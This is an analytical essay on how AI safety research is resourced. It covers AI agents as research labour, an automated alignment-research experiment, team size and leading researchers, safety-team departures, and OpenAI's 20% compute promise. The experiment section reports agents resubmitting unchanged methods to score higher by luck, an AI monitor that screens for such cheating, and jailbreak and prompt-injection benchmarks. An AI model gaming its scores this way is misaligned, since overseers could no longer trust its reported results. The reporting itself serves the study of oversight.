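A team with such agents has to divide its chips between running them and running the experiments they design. Suppose that agents running on all of the team's chips would supply ten times as much labour as its people do. With a at 0.5 and output at 1 without agents, the best division depends heavily on the elasticity:

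| Elasticity | Best share of chips for agents | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.74 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.02 |

If experiments are hard to replace, the team gains only 27% from a workforce that could in principle be eleven times as large, because the team needs most of its chips for experiments. Outsiders can't check how AI companies split their chips between experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on the second use.

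Current AI agents can't do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so the human-only tasks eventually limit how much extra AI labour can raise output. If 20% of a project's work needs people and all its tasks come in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour for the rest can raise output at most fivefold, even after every researcher has moved to the human-only part. If only 10% needs people, the limit is tenfold. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the real limit could be lower.

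Safety teams have a particular reason to want this labour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes the April demonstration with nine agents, notes that models already help build their successors and raises the question of whether they can also speed up alignment research. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in language models.

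### An experiment with ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated safety research on a larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, they picked a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the misbehaviour.

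Each search began with four AI agents surveying the published research. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, and submit its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If a method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, a successor to the H100, and a separate program scored the result. The five agents could see one another's scores and code.

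The score combined three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The program took the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

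The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they usually helped in longer conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the failure. However, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability had too few questions to reliably reject drops of that size.

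For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which the study team then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The result Anthropic has publicized most is for deception, where it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%.

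Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents learned from around 150 scored attempts per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. That can't explain the gap on deception, but it could matter where the human and agent scores were closer. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest safety researchers.

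An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about $200 at the October rental price for an H100, excluding scoring. The total is close to the $1,200 that one human idea cost if the researcher used all eight hours. The agents had the advantage of making 150 attempts with feedback for about the same money as one human attempt without it.

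In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this score, so the result doesn't show that a few days of automated work can replace the full alignment training.

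### What still needs human judgement

Chen and colleagues gave 30 new searches a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 searches without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But people had already decided which failures to study, which benchmarks represented them and what counted as cheating. The agents without a human idea had also read the human-written research on each failure.

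The choice of benchmarks had a large effect. When one group of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page that a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). A team that had only the first benchmark would have thought the problem was mostly solved. For the main experiment, people inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers from every benchmark before accepting it. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title is more accurate because it limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

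Agents do much worse when nobody can give them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and neither result measures safety research specifically. But many safety questions are similarly open-ended, such as whether a model will behave as well after release as it did in tests.

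People also have to judge whether automated work is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, where results can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company could then release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe. Deliberate cheating is somewhat easier to find. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. But the monitor was an AI model, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid it. Checking all 1,601 methods by hand, at one hour each, would take one person about 40 weeks.

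Research on some failures would run short of compute before it ran short of human judgement. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. A search with 150 attempts costs about $200 in training chips if each attempt uses one chip for half an hour. If each attempt needed 1,000 chips for two weeks, the search would cost about $138 million at October's rental price. Cheap AI labour would reduce that bill by almost nothing, so someone would have to choose the few experiments worth running.

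## How team size and leading researchers affect output

In the production function above, a team with ten times the staff and compute produces ten times as much. Real teams rarely do that well, because members spend time keeping one another informed and some produce far more than others.

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs. If everyone spent half an hour a week talking with each colleague, each person would spend 4.5 hours a week on these conversations in the smaller team and 24.5 hours in the larger one.

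A simple way to describe the effect on results is:

Output = n^k

Suppose a team of n people produces n^k times as much as one person. If k is 1, doubling the team doubles its output. If k is 0.5, doubling the team multiplies output by only 1.41, and the team has to quadruple to produce twice as much.

| People | Pairs | Output if k = 0.5 | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
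| 10 | 45 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 190 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and fixed compute can push k below 1 just as coordination can. With a weight of 0.5 on staff, an elasticity of 1 and fixed compute, the production function also gives output proportional to the square root of staff. A growing team can therefore have a k of 0.5 without losing any output to coordination, because its new members share the same chips. If coordination also reduces the useful labour of n people to n^0.8, k falls to 0.4 and doubling the staff adds 32% to output. A manager who sees output per person falling can't tell from that alone whether the team needs better organisation or more chips.

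Managers can avoid much of the growth in working relationships as a team expands by splitting it into groups. If fifty people work in five groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, they need 235 working relationships instead of 1,225. However, a researcher in one group may never hear that another group has already tried the same idea.

### What large and small teams produce

The best-known study of team size in science is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). For each work they calculated a disruption index:

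D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the work. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the work as a new starting point. A score near −1 means they kept citing the older research alongside it, so the work developed an existing line of research.

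Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for subject matter and compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes.

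The finding that small teams produce more disruptive work may apply less to AI companies. It failed consistently only in fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the journal database misses much of their work. AI is one of those fields. Small teams with government funding were also no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because they had to follow the plans they had proposed. A small safety team that answers to company managers may face similar pressure.

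Later papers have criticised the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index falls over time because reference lists are getting longer. They found that its relationship with team size was very small and turned positive at eight or more co-authors. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams cite more references, and that each extra reference gives later papers another chance to count towards B or R. When they randomly deleted references until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths, disruption rose with team size. It also rose with team size on their new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

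Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu was also the original study's lead author. They point to a Nobel Prize-winning paper that extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter. Its score is −0.55 on the original index, which fits that history, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 became positive on the new one. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were more likely than single authors to produce the most strongly developmental 5%. This is decent evidence that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't test whether small teams produce more of the highly disruptive work.

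If the disruption index is valid at all, who is on a team matters far more for how disruptive its work is than whether the team has two members or seven. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of a statistical analysis of team size and disruption, and judged 60 of them equally defensible. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of those 60, but the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation. The difference between a median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation.

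These studies don't provide a value for k, because they compare papers rather than how much work teams complete per person. Disruption is also only one thing a company might want from safety research. Checking whether a known deception detector still works on a new frontier model is developmental work, and a company that skipped it could release a dangerous model.

### Leading researchers and their colleagues

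Scientific output is very unequal. Wu and colleagues collected the publication records of 88,863 scholars. The most productive had contributed to 924 articles, while more than 10,000 had contributed to just one. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², which roughly describes the usual pattern. Under this rule, if nobody wrote more than 100 papers, the most productive tenth or so would account for about 56% of authorships. But paper counts exaggerate differences in ability, because senior scientists often share credit for work their staff did, and early success brings money and equipment that make later success easier.

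Losing a leading scientist could therefore reduce research output much more than losing an average one, especially if colleagues depended on the leader's ideas. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; journal version 2010) tested this using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compared 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died. Because the deaths were unexpected, the results are unlikely to reflect collaborators leaving a leader whose research was already failing.

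The co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 8%, or by 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover. Each star had 47 co-authors on average, so their combined loss equalled the output of 2.4 to 3.8 typical co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the reason. Co-authors of stars with close ties to the main American funding agency did not lose more than others, which counts against the idea that stars mainly helped colleagues get money. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference either, but working on similar topics did. The study's estimates imply that the quarter of co-authors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's lost about a sixth, compared with 6.5% for the rest. The researchers conclude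 that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

A leader's absence can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the specialties of 452 life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those specialties, but articles by other scientists increased by 8.6% on average, and an unusually large share of the new articles became highly cited. In the published version, Azoulay et al. (2019) suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge these leaders.

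These studies concern science in general, and the ones on leading researchers cover only the life sciences. The co-authors mostly ran their own laboratories, and their last joint paper with the star was on average nine years old. Members of a safety team work under their leader every day and depend on that leader to get chips, so losing that leader could hurt them sooner and more severely. But a researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, may keep publishing, perhaps at a rival company.

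### What departures have cost safety teams

When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses research capacity, meaning working time, skill and knowledge of its models. It may also lose someone with the internal influence to get chips for a project, object to a launch or persuade executives to take a worrying result seriously. Losing that influence can reduce capacity further if the team gets fewer chips as a result. With a weight of 0.5 on staff, losing half its chips reduces a thirty-person team's output as much as losing fifteen people.

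OpenAI probably lost both leading researchers and a large share of its safety staff in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, said in August that only about 16 remained of some 30 staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work). Co-founder John Schulman was among those who had left. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, had resigned in May, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

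With a k of 0.5, a fall from 30 people to 16 would reduce output by 27%, assuming the people who left were typical. If instead three of the fourteen were leaders who each produced as much as five ordinary researchers, nobody like them remained, and individual outputs add up, the loss would be 62%. Both figures are for OpenAI alone. Leike went to Anthropic, so some of what OpenAI lost moved to safety research there.

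Some turnover is normal at AI companies. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported estimates by the venture capital firm SignalFire that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. These figures cover staff in general. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that OpenAI kept only 53% of its AGI safety staff over a period of months, although this is one former employee's estimate for a small group.

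Kokotajlo said that safety researchers had lost influence as well as numbers. He told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish about risks. He also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Three board members focused on AGI safety had lost their seats after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo had left because he disagreed with the company's direction. A count of the safety requests that managers refused before and after the departures would be better evidence than his impression or OpenAI's statement.

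The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. A company can close a team without losing research capacity if the members continue their work elsewhere in the company, but the members lose a manager who could ask for staff and chips on the team's behalf.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 removed almost no safety research capacity. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a model, and had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", but said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

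Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, so he probably had far more influence as a former employee than as a new one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is more informative about safety research than the resignation, because it indicates that he doesn't see the main obstacle as simply a shortage of people to carry out an agreed programme.

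When David Robinson left OpenAI, the company lost experience, and perhaps influence, more than research capacity. Over three and a half years, he led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the company's framework for deciding whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

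Other losses around the same time may have reduced research capacity more. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left and that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information.

People who resign in protest are more likely than those who stay to think the company is failing, while those who stay have jobs and often shares to protect. Accounts from people who resigned are therefore better evidence about particular events than about how most of the safety staff see the company.

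### A few excellent researchers or a larger team

The case for a small team of excellent researchers is that some researchers produce more than others, small teams need less coordination, and chips are scarce. With 100,000 chip-hours a month, a team of ten has 10,000 per researcher, while a team of fifty has 2,000. The right ten might also choose better experiments. Robinson's view of alignment supports this position to some extent. On Ezra Klein's podcast, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, he called alignment a science problem that researchers don't know how to solve, and said the cause wasn't a lack of resources or effort. A company in that position needs new ideas more than extra people to apply the old ones.

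Excellent researchers are expensive, though. Nolan reports that some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year. That amount would pay the salaries of twenty people at $500,000 each, the top of OpenAI's advertised range for alignment researchers, or ten people if equity and overheads double the cost of each. With a k of 0.5, adding ten to twenty people to a team of thirty raises its output by 15% to 29%, so a researcher paid $10 million would have to raise output by at least that much to be as good a use of the money.

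The study of sudden deaths suggests that a star might raise colleagues' output by 5% to 8%. To make up the rest, the star's own research would have to be worth about two to seven times an average member's. Scientific output is unequal enough that this is plausible for the right person. But Azoulay and colleagues chose their stars based on past prizes, grants and citations, whereas a company has to choose before it knows how the person's next ideas will turn out.

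The case for a larger team is stronger when the method is known but there is a lot of work to do. Even a brilliant theorist could not have produced Google DeepMind's suite of autoencoders alone, for example. Engineers can build such systems once for everyone, and managers can keep groups from duplicating experiments. A larger team can also have people who didn't develop a method check whether it works, and it can survive a resignation more easily. But if one member of a ten-person team produces as much as the other nine combined, losing that person halves the team's output.

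A larger team also helps when the new hires have skills that the existing staff lack. As far as Robinson knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience in aircraft safety or in running nuclear reactors. He wants AI companies to hire from those fields. Such hires might add little to alignment theory, but they would improve safety operations, mainly because they know how to design procedures that prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

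AI agents weaken part of the case for hiring more people. They have done well when given a score to improve, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but much worse on open-ended questions. If that pattern holds more widely, companies will need fewer people to try variations on a known method, and researchers who can choose good questions and recognise misleading answers will become more valuable.

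For open-ended safety research, the evidence therefore favours spending first on a few strong researchers, then on enough engineers to run their experiments and a manager with enough influence to get them chips. Hiring more people makes most sense for large, well-defined projects, and only if compute grows with the team.

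## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's Superalignment team started with advantages that few safety teams have had. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led it, and OpenAI had publicly promised compute for the problem they were working on. The team lasted less than eleven months. People familiar with its work have since said that it received only a small part of that compute. OpenAI maintains that it is keeping its promise, which was worded loosely enough that both claims could be true.

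### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), written by Leike and Sutskever, announced the promise on 5 July. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The research plan required a lot of compute. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast numbers of chips. They also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether their methods would catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

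In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the amount promised would not grow if it bought more later. OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The compute was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, although it called the new team its main bet in basic research. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse.

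People dropped much of this detail when they repeated the promise. On a podcast later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike still spoke of compute "secured so far". But in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Readers could easily take that wording to include chips OpenAI had yet to buy, which would make the promise many times larger.

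### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. He wrote in a post that CNN (2024) quoted, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", and added that the research had become harder and harder to do, but he gave no figures.

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team's regular compute budget was far below the promised amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. The sources said researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between quarterly budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

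All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had promised 20% of that fixed total, so the later growth of its compute can't explain the shortfall.

The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, to stand in for people supervising superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

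Five of the sources said the shortage became worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal, and he never returned to work after Altman came back. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

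The six sources for these accounts were anonymous and may resent managers for refusing their requests. They probably also knew one another's views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent accounts would be. But they spoke despite fearing for their jobs or their shares, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

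Comparing how often other teams' flex requests were refused would help explain these refusals. If managers were refusing most requests from every team, that would show that chips were scarce, but not that safety was the lowest priority. Scarcity is a weaker excuse for the low quarterly budget, because a promise of a fixed amount of compute is most useful when there isn't enough for everyone.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026) gave a more specific figure. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

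The investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei left OpenAI more than two years before the team existed, so his notes can't be the source of the figure. Tech Brew doesn't identify the source or specify whether the percentage refers to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to the larger amount it had later. The figure fits Kahn's account, but some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

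If the team worked on the oldest hardware, its percentage of the company's chips would overstate its share of compute. For example, a team with 2% of a company's chips, each a third as fast as the rest, has about 0.7% of the company's total computing speed. Older chips also tend to have less memory, which makes experiments on the largest models harder.

After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI said it was bringing the researchers into its broader research arm. This approach has some merit, because people who work alongside the developers of a new model can influence it sooner. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

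OpenAI also changed which kind of safety work it emphasised. Kahn writes that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike with a plan that put much more weight on testing models under development than on finding ways to make future, more powerful models safe. The compute promised in 2023 was for making those future models safe.

### How OpenAI restated the promise

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20% "of its computing resources" into safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was using for that research. The senators also left out "secured to date", so they described a larger promise than the one OpenAI had published.

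Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the commitment. Kwon wrote that it covered at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", over "a multi-year period", and was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team. In his answer on the 20%, he did not say how much compute OpenAI had used so far.

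Altman posted his own version on 1 August. In the text NDTV reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, as it had said the previous July.

| Date | Who | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever | Compute "secured to date" | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment |
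| 31 July 2024 | Kwon | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "A multi-year period" | AI safety across the company |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" | Not stated | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

Kwon's claim that the compute was never for one team alone was reasonable, because the announcement had mentioned many teams. The larger change was that "safety efforts" could easily include both superintelligence alignment and the safety of existing products, which OpenAI had treated as separate in 2023. Altman's version was also stronger in one respect, because 20% of "the computing resources", taken literally, means a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has, which is far more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023.

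The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* interpreted Altman as promising at least 20% of OpenAI's compute for "safety measures", which could include monitoring and filters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, puts the extra compute used by OpenAI's more recent monitoring at about a fifth. This overhead is a different quantity from the 20% promised in 2023.

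Later statements from OpenAI and its former staff haven't clarified the promise much. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Nobody outside the company knows how much work he would call safety-adjacent. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had become more focused on products over time. Her testimony supports Leike's view of OpenAI's priorities but doesn't show how many chips the team received.

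### How growth shrinks a fixed amount

A company's compute can grow so fast that a fifth of what it has today becomes a small share within two years. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the share is:

Share after t years = 20% ÷ (annual growth factor)^t

Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and the company sets aside a fifth of its chips at the start and adds none later.

| Years since the promise | Total compute (start = 1) | Set-aside compute as a share of the total |
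|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.9 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 35.9 | 0.56% |
| 4 | 118.6 | 0.17% |

OpenAI's compute may have grown faster than this. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4.1-fold a year. OpenAI probably had fewer than 100,000 in July 2023, so a fifth of its compute then was probably no more than 20,000. That would have been at most about 1.2% of its compute at the end of 2025.

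Even this fixed amount would have been enormous for the researchers. Running 20,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million. A team of 25 would have had 800 chips per person, compared with 40 to 80 if it had received 1% to 2% of the company's chips instead of 20%.

The team was asking for more chips than it had, so it had not reached the limit of what it could use well. Managers could have granted many more of its requests and still stayed well below 20%. OpenAI could argue that 25 people couldn't have made good use of 800 chips each, which may be true, at least before they had built the automated researcher that was supposed to use most of the compute.

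### Which readings OpenAI could claim to have met

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The interpretation matters a great deal. Suppose a company starts with 10,000 chips and its fleet grows smoothly 3.3-fold a year. Over four years, the fleet supplies about 985,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year).

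| Reading of "20%" | Safety's chips | Chip-years over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the fleet as it grows | 2,000, rising to 237,000 | 197,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of the starting chips, every year | 2,000 throughout | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 5% of the starting chips, every year | 500 throughout | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% of the starting chips for three years, then 17% | 100, then 1,700 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

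People could describe any of these readings as a promise of 20%, but the most generous gives safety almost a hundred times as much compute as the least generous.

If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team a fifth of its July 2023 compute in the team's only year, and so would have broken the promise as many people understood it. OpenAI could still claim to have kept the promise as a company if other teams used the rest of that fifth on superintelligence alignment. Kahn's sources knew about one team's budget and might not have known about all of this work. But OpenAI hasn't published any evidence that other teams used that much.

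It is easier to argue that OpenAI kept its promise if the promise meant 5% a year. Suppose that the New Yorker's upper figure of 2% refers to OpenAI's total compute in May 2024, and that this total had been growing 3.3-fold a year. The total would then have been about 2.7 times as large as in July 2023, so the team's 2% would have equalled 5.4% of the July 2023 total. If the 2% refers to the July 2023 total instead, the team received less than half of the required 5%. Either figure could be lower if the team was given old hardware.

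If the promise lets OpenAI deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody can say before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken it. Delivering it that late would also take up little of OpenAI's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, even a fifth of the starting compute for all four years would be at most 80,000 chip-years, less than 5% of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could supply in one year.

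A reasonable argument for waiting is that AI agents can do much more research in 2026 than in 2023, so an hour of compute may now produce more safety knowledge. But compute that arrives in 2027 can't help researchers find problems in models OpenAI released in 2024 or 2025. If OpenAI had planned to wait, it could also have told the team, so that they knew how much compute they could use in the meantime.

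Kwon's and Altman's versions of the promise are the easiest for OpenAI to defend, because they let it count work from every team and don't define "safety". A company could count routine pre-release tests or all its training on human feedback as safety work, and might reach 20% without giving any more chips to superintelligence research.

The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that OpenAI gave its main team for this research much less compute than the announcement led people to expect. It can't establish how much compute other teams used for the same purpose or how much OpenAI has provided since May 2024. No one can know what the team would have discovered with more chips. OpenAI could answer the questions about quantities by publishing a table of quarterly chip-hours, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against its claim to be on course.

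### What a checkable promise would need

A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check such a promise would have to settle five things in advance.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in July 2023 | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | All R&D compute used in the quarter, in H100-equivalent hours |
| Period | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for every quarter until a stated date |
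| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | Listed research topics, excluding routine monitoring and standard tests |
| Owner of the allocation | Nobody named | A named research leader who can assign the hours without further approval |
| Reporting | None promised | Hours promised, used and refused, published every quarter |

The best way to define a compute promise depends on what the company wants to guarantee. A fixed number of chip-hours lets researchers plan large experiments, but becomes a small share of the company's compute as it grows. A percentage of R&D compute keeps pace with capability research, but the number of hours could fall if the company shifts chips from R&D to serving customers. A careful company would promise whichever amount is larger. It would also count H100-equivalent hours instead of chip-hours, so that it couldn't meet its target by substituting the same number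 of older, slower chips.

A quarterly minimum could interfere with a large training run, which may need a solid block of chips for several months. The company could allow a shortfall in one quarter if it made up the hours within a year. It would need a similar rule for chips that safety researchers can't use immediately, such as lending them to other teams in exchange for the same number of hours later. Without such a rule, researchers might run useless experiments to protect their share.

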